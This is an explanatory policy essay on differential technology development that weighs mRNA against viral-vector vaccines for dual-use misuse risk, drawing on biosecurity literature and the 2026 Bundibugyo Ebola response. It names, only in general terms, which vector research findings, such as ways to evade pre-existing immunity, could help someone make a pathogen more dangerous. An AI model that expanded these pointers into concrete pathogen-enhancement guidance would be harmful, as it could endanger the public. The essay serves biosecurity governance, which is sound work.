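# mRNA vaccines as a less dual-use substitute in differential technology development

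## The 2022 proposal and the two kinds of vaccine it compares

mRNA vaccines and viral-vector vaccines do much the same job. Each gets a person's own cells to make a protein from a pathogen, and the immune system responds to that protein. In 2022 five researchers, four of them at the University of Oxford, used the pair to illustrate a general strategy for managing dangerous technology: favour mRNA vaccines over viral-vector ones, because skill at engineering viruses for medicine may also help someone engineer a virus that causes a pandemic.

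Differential technology development is a strategy for lowering a risk by changing the relative timing of technologies, advancing those that reduce the risk and delaying those that increase it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) took low-emission energy as their model. Solar panels supply the same electricity as coal plants with lower emissions, rather than making the plants themselves cleaner. The sooner solar panels become cheap, the less coal people burn. Sandbrink and colleagues asked whether the same strategy could work for risks from synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

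### Two routes to the same protein

Research is dual-use if it has a good purpose but someone could also use it to cause harm. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* quotes the World Health Organization's 2020 definition of a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", which covers work that someone could easily misapply. Almost any biology is dual-use in the loose sense, so *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, a book chapter on how to govern such research, describes a spectrum of hazard with no clear line between safe and unsafe work. The vaccine example needs only a ranking on that spectrum. mRNA research can be open to some misuse, as long as it is less open to it than viral-vector research. The chapter also gives a reason to distrust such rankings, since the scientists who studied metals probably had no idea that metallurgy would be a foundation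 for nuclear weapons.

A vaccine platform is a reusable carrier and production method. To make a vaccine against a new disease, developers change one component and keep the rest. The Belfer Center's *Technology Factsheet*, a 2020 Harvard briefing, calls this "plug-and-play". Viral vectors and mRNA are both platforms. This makes the choice between them more important, because money spent on a platform builds methods and skills that carry over to every later vaccine of the same type.

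A viral-vector vaccine uses a virus that developers have modified so that it doesn't cause disease. The best-known carriers are adenoviruses, a family that includes some causes of the common cold. Developers insert DNA into the virus's genome that encodes the antigen, the part of the target pathogen that they want the immune system to respond to. After injection, the virus enters the recipient's cells and delivers this DNA. The cells transcribe it into messenger RNA (mRNA), which they use as a template to build the antigen protein. This sequence comes from an overview of vaccine technologies by ICON (2025), a company that runs clinical trials. *Biological threat preparedness through vaccine development and stockpiling* gives two examples whose vectors cannot replicate, AstraZeneca's Vaxzevria and Johnson & Johnson's Jcovden, both used during the COVID-19 pandemic.

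An mRNA vaccine starts halfway through the same process. Manufacturers make the messenger RNA and enclose it in tiny particles of fat for injection. Cells take up the particles and build the protein directly from the RNA, so the vaccine needs neither a virus to carry it nor DNA for the cell to transcribe. Makers of viral-vector vaccines have to grow a virus in living cells, whereas mRNA manufacturing is cell-free, which *Advances in Vaccines Against Infectious Diseases* counts among the platform's main advantages.

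For the person who gets the injection, the two vaccines are fairly alike. Neither alters the DNA of the recipient's cells, and in both cases the cells make the antigen only until the body clears the RNA or the vector, as an industry expert explains in PharmTech's *Genetic vaccine platforms demonstrate their potential*. But developing viral vectors requires skill in modifying and growing viruses, while developing mRNA vaccines requires skill in RNA chemistry and fat particles. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, Sandbrink said that researchers in gene therapy, cancer and vaccine development now all engineer viruses to deliver treatments, and he worried that some of their methods could transfer to pandemic pathogens. The vaccine itself is not the concern, because the virus in a dose of Vaxzevria cannot multiply and so will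 not start an outbreak.

### Why the order of arrival might matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on human extinction, under the slightly longer name "differential technological development". In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied it to advanced AI and asked how the danger would change if AI arrived before or after other technologies. Later writers usually cite the book, and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper with four others, mistakenly dates the idea's first statement to it.

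The case for reordering technologies instead of banning the bad ones relies on another of Bostrom's ideas, the "technology completion conjecture". It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. *Differential Technology Development*, a later book chapter by Sandberg, explains the conjecture at length and tests it against the history of prohibitions. Canada outlawed margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please its dairy industry. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption and mostly failed, because code is easy to copy. Bans have worked better on technologies that need large, expensive and visible facilities, such as nuclear weapons, or that hardly anyone wants, such as human reproductive cloning, but Sandberg finds none that worked completely. Viral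 engineering looks like a poor candidate for a ban on these criteria, because it fits in an ordinary laboratory and many people want it for excellent reasons.

The order in which technologies are invented, however, is often an accident. Sandberg points out that there was no obvious reason vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, he argues, they would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas.

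If the conjecture is strictly true, though, every important capability eventually arrives, so favouring mRNA vaccines can only delay skill in viral engineering, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time. Sandbrink seems to accept this. On Hear This Idea, he asked whether the world can hold off on the ability to create pandemics until it can robustly contain them. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who joined him in the interview, expects the knowledge of how to make pandemic viruses to become public eventually, and uses the slogan "Delay, detect, defend" to describe what to do until then.

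Part of what the 2022 paper added was a new audience for Bostrom's idea, which had circulated for years among people who worry about existential risk. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink and colleagues said they wanted to bring it to the wider research and policy community, particularly the field of responsible innovation, which studies how to steer research towards social benefit. Efforts in that field had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. The paper proposed looking across a whole portfolio of technologies and exploiting the ways some make others less dangerous.

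### Four kinds of technology

The authors sort technologies by their effect on a given risk. Energy and climate supply an example of each kind.

| Category | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing technology | Causes gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal-fired power plants |
| Safety technology | Changes a risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at those plants |
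| Defensive technology | Protects against a risky technology without changing it | Sea walls |
| Substitute technology | Gives the same benefit as a risky technology with less risk | Solar power |

The categories are less distinct than a table suggests. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car unchanged, but one could just as well treat an airbag as a change to the car and class it as safety. A clearer defensive example in his chapter is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Engineers are deploying it before such machines become powerful enough to break today's codes, and it doesn't change the quantum computer itself.

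A technology's category also depends on which risk one has in mind. mRNA vaccines are a substitute for viral-vector vaccines because they offer similar protection against disease while, if the argument is right, teaching the world less about how to engineer viruses. They are also a defensive technology against outbreaks. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence and security publication, recommends them for that role, as a fast and adaptable countermeasure at a time when researchers are training AI models on viral genomes. Esvelt also wants the capacity to make mRNA vaccines very quickly, but he warned on Hear This Idea against thinking that it would be enough, noting that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected more than a quarter of Americans within 100 days of first being sequenced.

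Viral-vector and mRNA vaccines are both defensive technologies, so the protection mRNA vaccines offer is a reason to prefer them only if they protect people better or sooner. Otherwise, the preference has to rest on a difference in misuse risk. Confusing the role of mRNA vaccines as a defense with their role as a substitute with less misuse risk makes the case for substitution look stronger than it is. Acting on the preference also does harm if it slows down viral-vector vaccines, which save lives too.

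Sandberg illustrates biological substitution with self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which some researchers have proposed. A transmissible virus would carry the vaccine from animal to animal and so protect a population in which human diseases might originate. Sandberg thinks such vaccines clearly pose biosecurity risks and suggests that non-viral delivery could achieve the same end more safely. The risk is easier to see here than with human vaccines, because the product itself is an engineered virus that people would release to spread. But equal benefit is harder to believe, because a self-spreading vaccine can reach animals nobody can catch, while a vaccine without a transmissible carrier has to reach each animal some other way, perhaps through bait. Non-viral delivery would therefore be only a partial substitute. The gap in benefit between mRNA and viral-vector vaccines is surely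 narrower, since health workers have to inject both, but we need evidence to tell whether it is narrow enough.

Sandbrink's preferred example, gene therapy, is closer to the vaccine one. He told Hear This Idea that, among gene therapy projects of similar promise, funders could prefer those that use no virus to those that advance viral engineering. If only a viral approach would work, they could favour modifications that the virus does not pass on to its offspring. He called this differential technology development "to some extent in action". In the paper's terms, the non-viral therapy is a substitute, and the non-heritable modification looks more like a safety technology.

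### Two conditions, and a more modest second version

Sandbrink and colleagues argue that differential technology development is useful in practice only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and can influence when technologies arrive relative to one another. They cautiously conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

Past failures to predict how technologies would be used explain the caution. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells both stories, still thinks foresight is feasible when the risk follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small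 steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition, because anyone who knew the energy in a nuclear reaction could tell that the bomb would be far more powerful than conventional explosives. Viral vectors meet it only partly. Virus engineering is their defining feature, but harm also requires somebody to apply the methods to a dangerous pathogen, and the design of a vaccine does not show how hard that is.

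Solar power is an encouraging precedent for changing the timing of a technology. Its price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped, a pattern known as Swanson's law. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11% of its original price. Cheaper panels sell in greater numbers, which leads to the next doubling, so early support can start a process that later continues largely on its own. The history of mRNA vaccines also suggests that there is some room to change when a technology arrives. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, traces the concept to 1988, but it took the crisis of 2020 to speed up development and deployment.

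Speeding up a technology is also easier to organise than slowing one down. Sandberg observes that a single willing funder is enough to get a protective technology started, even if every other funder misjudges it. To delay a technology, nearly everyone has to agree, because one laboratory that carries on can undo everyone else's restraint. For example, a foundation can pay for mRNA vaccine research by itself, but it cannot stop others from improving viral vectors.

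The two conditions are also in tension. Early in a technology's life, people can still redirect it but rarely know what it will do. By the time they know, its investors, users and factories make it hard to redirect. Scholars of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. The October 2022 abstract of *Differential technology development* offered a partial answer with its finding that the approach could still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. That would matter for viral-vector vaccines, which doctors have already given to large numbers of people. The December 2023 revision of the abstract omits the finding.

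The revision also made the idea more modest. The 2022 subtitle called it "a responsible innovation principle", and the abstract said the principle "calls for" using the risk-reducing interactions between technologies. In the later version, Sandbrink and colleagues offer "one lens" that may help to generate options for governance, which people should then weigh more broadly, and they add that it does not replace other forms of responsible innovation. Oddly, the list of possible actions grew at the same time, from delaying risky technologies to delaying or halting them. For vaccines, the change from principle to lens matters more. Under the principle, a funder who accepts the misuse argument should back mRNA, whereas under the lens that is one option to weigh alongside considerations such as cost, effectiveness and ease of delivery.

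*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed article, has since renamed the idea. It keeps the categories and both conditions, but retains "differential technological development" only among its keywords. Sandbrink's doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), had already suggested a smaller practical step, that funders use dual-use risk as a tiebreaker between projects that are borderline for funding. Under that rule, dual-use risk would favor an mRNA project over a viral-vector project only when the two were otherwise about equally good.

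## Why viral-vector research is easier to misuse than mRNA research

Jonas Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, compared the dual-use risks of vaccine platforms in 2021, a year before the broader paper on differential technology development. They gave two reasons to think viral-vector research is relatively easy to misuse. It can produce findings that would help someone alter a pathogen, and it increases the number of people who know how to engineer viruses. They judged that RNA vaccines have "relatively little" dual-use potential.

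Both reasons involve transfer of know-how, meaning the use of findings or skills from harmless work to make or alter a dangerous pathogen. Someone could also misuse a vector directly, by making it carry something harmful. But Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues argued in *Insidious Insights* (2022), a paper on gene therapy, that a vector unable to spread might injure individuals but would be unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Know-how is more worrying because someone could apply it to a virus that does spread.

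Weapons scientists have tried this kind of transfer on purpose. Sandbrink told the Hear This Idea podcast that the Soviet biological weapons programme explored genetic changes in a harmless relative of a dangerous virus so that it could make the same changes in the dangerous one. This is weaker evidence about vaccine laboratories, whose staff are not looking for anything to transfer.

### Findings about immunity, and people with skills

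Sandbrink and Koblentz were most concerned by findings on how viruses can get past human immunity. Someone who has already caught the virus a vector is made from may have antibodies that block the vaccine before it delivers its gene. Vaccination also leaves people with some immunity to the vector, which makes it harder to reuse for another disease. Developers therefore have a good reason to study how a virus could evade this immunity, but a pathogen with the same ability could infect people protected by an earlier infection or vaccination.

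The more general this knowledge is, the more of it would transfer. Changes to the surface of a virus tend to be specific to that virus, according to *Insidious Insights*. Much gene therapy relies on adeno-associated virus, a carrier that cannot multiply without the help of a second virus, so knowledge specific to it is hard to misuse. Sandbrink and his co-authors worried more about findings that apply to many viruses and about general-purpose methods, including computer models, that could replace scarce expertise. They recommended that researchers limit computational vector design, and the code and data they publish about it, to adeno-associated virus until there is a technical way to keep malicious users out.

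mRNA developers never face the problem of immunity to the vector. Fat particles do not provoke the antibodies that block a viral carrier, so these developers have no need to learn how a virus might escape them. This is a stronger argument than the observation that mRNA vaccines contain no virus, because it explains why the two groups of researchers would go looking for different things.

The two platforms also require different skills. Vaccine researchers who use viral vectors have worked with relatives of dangerous human viruses as well as with adenoviruses. The World Health Organization and the Medicines Patent Pool, which arranges licences for medicines, are now deliberately spreading mRNA skills through a programme whose work in Argentina is described in *From Global Insights to Local Action* (Delfino, Borgo et al., 2026). A similar programme for viral vectors would teach more people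 to grow and handle viruses.

Vector research adds to the number of people who can design a new or altered virus, a much rarer skill than building a known one. Kevin Esvelt estimated on Hear This Idea that tens of thousands already have the laboratory skills to build a known virus, so a few more people with only those skills might hardly matter. The shortage of design skill also links the two reasons, because one expert's published finding can reach many people who could not have discovered it.

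mRNA vaccine research has relatively little potential for misuse, but it still has some. All vaccine developers need to know which parts of a pathogen the immune system recognises and, for a virus that keeps changing, which changes weaken existing protection. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, observed that research on these questions had helped manufacturers update COVID-19 vaccines but could also inform someone who wanted to create a more dangerous variant. Developers need this knowledge for mRNA vaccines as much as for viral-vector vaccines, so switching platforms does not reduce that risk.

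Ordinary oversight would mostly miss work on harmless viruses that could be applied to dangerous ones. When Musunuri and colleagues wrote, federally funded institutions in the United States had to assess dual-use risk only for seven classes of experiment on 15 listed agents. In its *Biosecurity Strategy* (2024), the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a large funder of vaccine research, favours moving towards judging research by biological function instead of by pathogen. One reason it gives is that AI design tools can now produce working molecules whose sequences do not occur in nature. CEPI admits that the change will be difficult for funders, including itself. Choosing between vaccine platforms is a cruder approach, but a funder can do it without first working out how to assess every experiment.

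### Safer choices within vector research

Sandbrink and Koblentz allowed that developers could keep using viral vectors and get round immunity by treating the finished particles instead of rewriting the virus's genome. Like the non-heritable changes that Sandbrink suggested for gene therapy, this treatment would be of little use to someone who wanted a pathogen that spreads, because the virus would not pass the change on when it multiplied. Most viral-vector vaccines do not multiply in the body, so they lose nothing if the change is not inherited, although the treatment adds a manufacturing step.

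Developers could also choose vectors from viruses that do not cause human disease. Oxford and AstraZeneca did something close to this when they based their COVID-19 vaccine on a chimpanzee adenovirus. Few people have prior immunity to that virus, so the developers had less need to engineer the vector to evade immunity.

In *Widening the Framework for Regulation of Dual-Use Research*, Sandbrink, Musunuri and Monrad also suggested reserving viral vectors for diseases that need the particular immune response they produce. If doctors used vectors less often, fewer people would become immune to them. Researchers would then have less reason to pursue the most worrying findings about vectors, which are ways to get around that immunity.

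The risk of misuse may therefore depend as much on choices within vector research as on the choice of platform. *Insidious Insights* ranks four kinds of work from least to most open to misuse: non-viral delivery, changes to a vector that its offspring do not inherit, inherited changes to viruses that cannot spread between people unaided, and inherited changes to viruses that can. Only the first step separates the platforms, since the other three categories all involve viral vectors. A funder who moved a project from the last category to the second might remove most of its risk while still using a vector.

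Still, these safer choices mainly limit the findings that could be misused. A researcher who works on a chimpanzee virus still learns to engineer viruses, and using a wider range of carriers could even give researchers experience with more viruses. Switching to mRNA reduces both the findings and the training, which is the best reason to prefer it to a more careful vector programme.

### Self-amplifying RNA narrows the gap

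RNA platforms also differ from one another. A self-amplifying RNA vaccine carries viral genes that let the RNA copy itself inside the cell, so a much smaller dose can produce a strong immune response. It lacks the genes for a complete viral shell and cannot spread. In their 2023 review *Rise of the RNA machines*, Wageningen University virologists Comes, Pijlman and Hick therefore call the approach "safe-by-design".

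People who develop self-amplifying RNA vaccines may learn something transferable, since they have to understand how a virus copies its genome, and some of them start from virus families that include human pathogens. Conventional mRNA work requires neither. Self-amplifying RNA research is probably somewhat closer to viral-vector research in how easily it can be misused than conventional mRNA research is, though no research from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much closer.

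The delivery method also matters. Developers can deliver self-amplifying RNA in fat particles, as with ordinary mRNA, or in a shell of viral proteins. A viral shell brings back the possibility of immunity to the carrier. But Comes and colleagues cite studies in which repeated doses in the same shell continued to work, so developers may have little reason to engineer a way past that immunity. Manufacturers also have to prevent the RNA from recombining with the genes that supply the shell, which could in theory restore a virus able to multiply, though nobody has observed this with the production systems designed to prevent it. Fat particles avoid both problems and keep the platform closer to the one Sandbrink and Koblentz recommended.

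By 2026, according to Delfino and colleagues, regulators had authorised three self-amplifying RNA vaccines for COVID-19, compared with six conventional mRNA vaccines. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, counted 53 RNA vaccines in clinical development in *The State of Innovation in Vaccines and Prophylactic Antibodies for Infectious Diseases* (2024), and 13 of them were self-amplifying. A funder who supports RNA vaccines without distinguishing between the two types could easily end up with a portfolio in which about a quarter of the projects use viral copying genes.

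### How much would a switch change?

Sandbrink and Koblentz raised perhaps the most serious difficulty for their own proposal, which is that gene therapy researchers do more work on viral vectors than vaccine researchers do. Even if the vaccine field abandoned vectors, other fields would still produce most of the findings and provide most of the training.

As an invented example, suppose the world does 100 units of viral-vector work a year, 15 of them for vaccines, and funders move 10 of those 15 to mRNA. Suppose also, for now, that mRNA work carries no risk. The reduction in risk then depends on how risky a unit of vector vaccine work is compared with a unit of other vector work.

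| Risk of a vaccine unit, if any other unit counts as 1 | Total risk before | Total risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| 5 | 160 | 110 | 31% |

The same shift in funding reduces risk about six times as much in the bottom row as in the top one. If each unit moved to mRNA retains a tenth of its former risk, the reduction falls only from 10% to 9% in the middle row and from 31% to 28% in the bottom row. In this example, an error about mRNA's residual risk would therefore matter less than an error about how vaccine work compares with gene therapy.

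One reason to expect a ratio above one is that much gene therapy uses adeno-associated virus, which cannot spread unaided, while some vaccine researchers have engineered relatives of human pathogens. But gene therapists also struggle with immunity to their vectors, and *Insidious Insights* is largely about the risks of their attempts to overcome it. Some cancer research uses vectors that are viruses that kill tumour cells, and according to CNTR Monitor, a German publication on technology and arms control, findings from that work are more likely to apply to pathogens than findings from gene therapy. A lot of cancer work among the other 85 units would therefore lower the ratio. This literature doesn't justify a ratio of five or any other figure.

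The table also assumes that risk falls in proportion to the amount of work. That is reasonable for training, since fewer projects train fewer people, but not for findings. Once one laboratory publishes a dangerous finding, it no longer matters that another chose not to look for it, so a switch can only delay the finding. Suppose that such a finding occurs at random, at a rate proportional to the total in the table, and that the expected wait is ten years without a switch. With one, the expected wait is about 11 years in the middle row and between 14 and 15 in the bottom row. One extra year is probably too short to build better defences, but four or five might be enough.

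Gene therapy may also offer a larger opportunity than vaccines. If funders moved a fifth of the other 85 units to non-viral delivery, total risk would fall by 17% in the middle row, more than with the vaccine switch. In the bottom row it would fall by only 11%, and vaccines would be the better place to start. However, *Insidious Insights* concedes that non-viral methods still have trouble reaching particular organs and cell types. Vaccines are easier because they do not usually have to reach one specific organ.

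### A ranking that rests on expert argument

Nobody seems to have measured the difference in misuse risk between the two platforms. The ranking rests on expert judgement, and it has fewer independent experts behind it than the number of papers might suggest. Musunuri and colleagues also wrote that mRNA vaccines carry "few dual-use risks", but they cited Sandbrink and Koblentz in support, who were both among their co-authors and also co-wrote *Insidious Insights*. Because these papers share authors, their agreement adds little to the original argument.

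Virologists and vector developers do not appear to have published a detailed reply. They may agree, or they may never have come across the argument, since Sandbrink complains that these fields do not think of their work as a security matter. The closest to an outside opinion is the foreword to CEPI's strategy by Richard Hatchett, who heads the organization. He accepts that techniques can transfer to harmful uses, writing that a solution to the problem of inserting genes could cure a disease or help a virus evade countermeasures. But he also warns that limits on how scientists develop their techniques would be hard to impose and could slow legitimate work. He does not say that viral vectors are worse than mRNA in this respect.

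It should be possible to measure some of this difference by comparing how often researchers who modify pathogens cite methods from vector and mRNA laboratories, or by tracking where people trained in each field go to work. Either study would cover only legitimate science, which is at best a proxy for what a malicious person might do. Sandbrink's thesis sketched a system of tiered dual-use scores for virological research. Such scores would still rest on expert judgement, but they would make experts' judgements easier to compare.

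A more direct measurement might be dangerous to publish, because showing exactly which vaccine findings would transfer to a pathogen, and how well, would give malicious readers the information that the policy aims to delay. Esvelt made a similar point on Hear This Idea, saying it was "not totally clear" that drawing attention to these risks does more good than harm, and that he and Sandbrink often debate it. Funders may therefore have to choose between platforms based on an argument whose details should not be tested in public.

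## Whether mRNA vaccines are as useful, and whether funders can bring about the shift

A funder who prefers mRNA vaccines because the research behind them is harder to misuse still needs them to protect people about as well as viral-vector vaccines. COVID-19 offers the best comparison because both kinds were widely used. In the first trials, mRNA vaccines were more than 90% effective after two doses. AstraZeneca's viral-vector vaccine was about 70% effective, and Johnson & Johnson's, which needed only one dose, was about 66% effective. The trials ran in different countries and counted different outcomes, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but mRNA vaccines worked at least as well against COVID-19.

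mRNA vaccines also did well outside trials. *The Lancet* published a large review of them in 2026, which the journalist Linda Geddes (2026), in *mRNA vaccines safe and effective, confirms Lancet review*, summarised for Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. In a synthesis of 68 studies, COVID-19 mRNA vaccines cut the risk of infection by 87%, of hospitalisation by 93% and of death by 94% in the first few weeks. Protection against infection then faded as time passed and new variants appeared, while protection against severe disease stayed high. The reviewers set out to assess mRNA rather than to compare it with vectors, so these figures can't tell us how much worse a vector would have done.

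On practical matters the comparison is more even.

| | mRNA vaccines | Viral-vector vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Doses in the first COVID-19 course | Two | Two (AstraZeneca) or one (Johnson & Johnson) |
| Storage | Ultra-cold at first, easier with newer formulations | An ordinary refrigerator for both COVID-19 vaccines, ultra-cold for the Ebola vaccine Ervebo |
| Cost | Production costs several times those of traditional vaccines | A few dollars a dose for AstraZeneca's during the pandemic |
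| Speed | Quick to redesign, and makers need no living cells | Quick to redesign, but makers have to grow a virus |
| Repeat doses | Boosters often needed, with no viral carrier for the body to block | Immunity to the carrier can weaken later doses |
| Rare serious side effects | Heart inflammation, at roughly 13 cases per million (Pfizer-BioNTech) or 36 per million (Moderna) | A clotting disorder, at roughly four cases per million doses (Johnson & Johnson) |

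Cost and storage matter most in poor countries. A rich country can pay several times more for a vaccine and keep it in special freezers, but a health ministry with a small budget may vaccinate fewer people, and the mRNA vaccine would then provide less benefit than the vaccine it replaces.

How long protection lasts is harder to judge. In *Biological threat preparedness through vaccine development and stockpiling*, Jungeun Lee describes the immune response to viral vectors as durable and lists the need for regular boosters among the drawbacks of mRNA vaccines, but gives no trial figures for either claim. Experience with COVID-19 doesn't settle which protects for longer, because the virus was changing while people's immunity faded.

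Side effects are separate from misuse risk. Heart inflammation harms the person who took the vaccine (and is more common after COVID-19 itself, as Geddes notes), whereas misuse of a finding about vectors could harm people who never took any vaccine. Someone could therefore think mRNA vaccines are slightly worse for patients and still prefer them to reduce the risk of misuse.

### Ebola, where viral vectors lead

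Ervebo, the best-established Ebola vaccine, needs one dose and uses a viral vector, a livestock virus that carries an Ebola gene. In a 2015 trial in Guinea, there were no Ebola cases ten or more days after vaccination among people who received it promptly. No mRNA vaccine against Ebola has comparable evidence.

Ervebo targets the species of Ebola virus formerly called Zaire. In 2026 a different species, Bundibugyo virus, caused a large outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the response was close to a race between vaccine platforms. CEPI (2026) announced on 1 June that it would fund three vaccine candidates, none of which was then in clinical development. Moderna received up to $50 million for an mRNA vaccine, according to EMJ GOLD's *CEPI pledges $61.8m to fast-track Ebola vaccines*. The University of Oxford received up to $8.6 million for a vaccine based on its chimpanzee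 adenovirus, and the non-profit IAVI received up to $3.2 million for one that uses the same type of carrier as Ervebo.

In June it was unclear which vaccine candidate would succeed. According to Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, IAVI's had the strongest laboratory and animal evidence, Oxford's had the best prospects for rapid manufacturing at scale, and mRNA offered a very quick route from design to manufacture. Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported that the first candidate had entered human trials by 23 July. It was presumably Oxford's, because Moderna announced the start of its own first trial on 4 August, according to ABC News' *Moderna begins Phase 1 clinical trial of Ebola vaccine* (2026).

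In November, experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended Oxford's and Moderna's vaccines for Tumaini, a trial in the Congo that offers vaccination to contacts of confirmed cases (WHO, *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances*, 2026). Researchers there had been testing since October whether Ervebo also protects against Bundibugyo. Oxford's vaccine joined the trial on 30 November, becoming the first vaccine designed for this virus to be tested for efficacy (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). By then the Congo had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. Moderna's vaccine had not yet joined, but on 27 November Euronews had reported a separate test of it in 224 volunteers (*Uganda begins Africa's first mRNA Ebola vaccine trial*, 2026).

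A viral vector vaccine reached efficacy testing first, with about a sixth of the CEPI money that Moderna received. This is only one case, the lead may be only weeks, and neither vaccine has efficacy results, but it counts against the common assumption that mRNA is always the fastest choice in an emergency. If CEPI had funded only the mRNA candidate in June, no vaccine designed for this virus would have been in efficacy testing by the end of November.

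### Where a switch is realistic

mRNA is strongest against respiratory viruses. American regulators had already approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) when, in 2026, they approved one for influenza in adults of 50 and over. For people over 65 the approval is temporary and depends on further evidence. Conventional flu vaccines take months to make and are typically less than 50% effective at preventing infection in a given year, as CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval* explains, and faster manufacturing could let makers match the vaccine to the virus more closely.

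The flu and RSV vaccines that mRNA competes with are not viral-vector vaccines, so replacing them may be good for patients but would not reduce work on viral vectors. COVID-19 is the respiratory disease where the two platforms competed, and buyers made most of the switch to mRNA without help from biosecurity policy. AstraZeneca withdrew its viral-vector vaccine from the European Union in 2024, citing a surplus of updated alternatives.

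Ebola vaccine developers, by contrast, rely heavily on viral vectors, so a switch to mRNA would remove more of the work that worries Sandbrink. But there is much less evidence that mRNA vaccines work against Ebola. Funders also cannot assume that mRNA will work against any disease they choose. Geddes mentions an mRNA vaccine that recently failed against congenital cytomegalovirus, one of the main causes of deafness in children. No viral-vector vaccine has succeeded against it either.

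Substitution therefore looks realistic now for respiratory viruses, and could become realistic for the Bundibugyo species of Ebola if Moderna's vaccine works. Giving up a proven single-dose vaccine for the Zaire species would be hard to defend. The most promising cases may be diseases such as HIV, for which mRNA vaccines are in trials and no platform has yet produced a licensed vaccine. Favouring mRNA there would not deprive patients of an existing vaccine, although funders may still be backing the wrong approach.

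### The risk of relying on one platform

In August 2026, CEPI added a Bundibugyo vaccine candidate from the Egyptian company Minapharm to its portfolio, with up to $16.5 million in funding. The candidate is another viral-vector vaccine, with a weakened poxvirus as its carrier. CEPI said in *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) that it chose the candidate because a portfolio built on different technologies has the best chance of producing a safe and effective vaccine.

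Another serious objection to favouring mRNA is that vaccines on the same platform can all fail for the same reason, such as an immune response of the wrong kind or a shortage of one ingredient. Suppose, for illustration, that each platform has a 20% chance of being unsuitable for a new disease, in which case every candidate on it fails. If the platform is suitable, each candidate has a 50% chance of working. A funder can afford four candidates.

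| Portfolio | Chance that at least one vaccine works |
|---|---|
| Four mRNA | 75% |
| Three mRNA, one viral-vector | 82% |
| Two mRNA, two viral-vector | 84% |

From an even split, the funder can halve its vector work and lose only two percentage points. It loses another seven if it drops the last vector candidate. The funder can therefore favour mRNA at the margin without abandoning vectors, and most of the value of diversity comes from keeping one good alternative. That alternative could be one of the safer kinds of vector, such as Oxford's.

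CEPI's Bundibugyo spending is already split roughly this way. About 64% of the $78.3 million it offered to Moderna, Oxford, IAVI and Minapharm was for the single mRNA candidate, with the rest spread over three vectors. Nothing in its announcements suggests that misuse risk influenced the split. During an outbreak that has killed thousands, even two percentage points may be too much to give up for a small reduction in a distant risk. The case for leaning towards mRNA is stronger between emergencies, when a wrong choice does less harm.

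### Misuse risk as an external cost

In *Panoptic dual-use management*, Sandbrink treats misuse risk as a negative externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who make the decision. For example, the owner of a coal plant earns the revenue while everyone shares the warming, so without a carbon price the owner burns too much coal. Similarly, a laboratory that improves a viral vector gets the publication and perhaps the patent, while the whole world bears the added risk of a pandemic.

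This explains why reviewing experiments one at a time is not enough. Sandbrink thinks such review works for the most hazardous research but misses risk spread over many projects that each add a little. Nobody would stop a single vector study because of the small risk it adds, just as nobody would stop a single car journey to protect the climate. He proposes giving funders and others a reason to count these small risks whenever they choose between projects.

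The mildest version is to use risk only as a tiebreaker between borderline proposals. Science loses very little from this, because the grant panel thought those proposals were about equally good. Sandbrink expects part of the benefit to come before review, as researchers who know the rule propose less risky projects.

A tiebreaker, though, gives risk almost no weight. A high enough carbon tax lets solar power beat coal even where coal is cheaper to produce, but a tiebreaker never lets an mRNA project beat a clearly better vector project. Its effect depends on how often proposals tie. Ties are probably common in academic grant-making, where reviewers struggle to separate good proposals. They must be much rarer among large vaccine contracts, since projects like Moderna's, at $50 million, and Oxford's, at $8.6 million, are clearly not interchangeable. The rule would therefore work best in early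 research, where many of the transferable findings about vectors are also likely to be made.

### How CEPI handles biosecurity

CEPI would be an obvious funder to try this. When it published its *Biosecurity Strategy* in September 2024, it managed a research portfolio of about $3.1 billion in more than 50 countries. CEPI says that fewer than 6% of countries oversee dual-use research, so for some laboratories a funder's conditions may be the only check.

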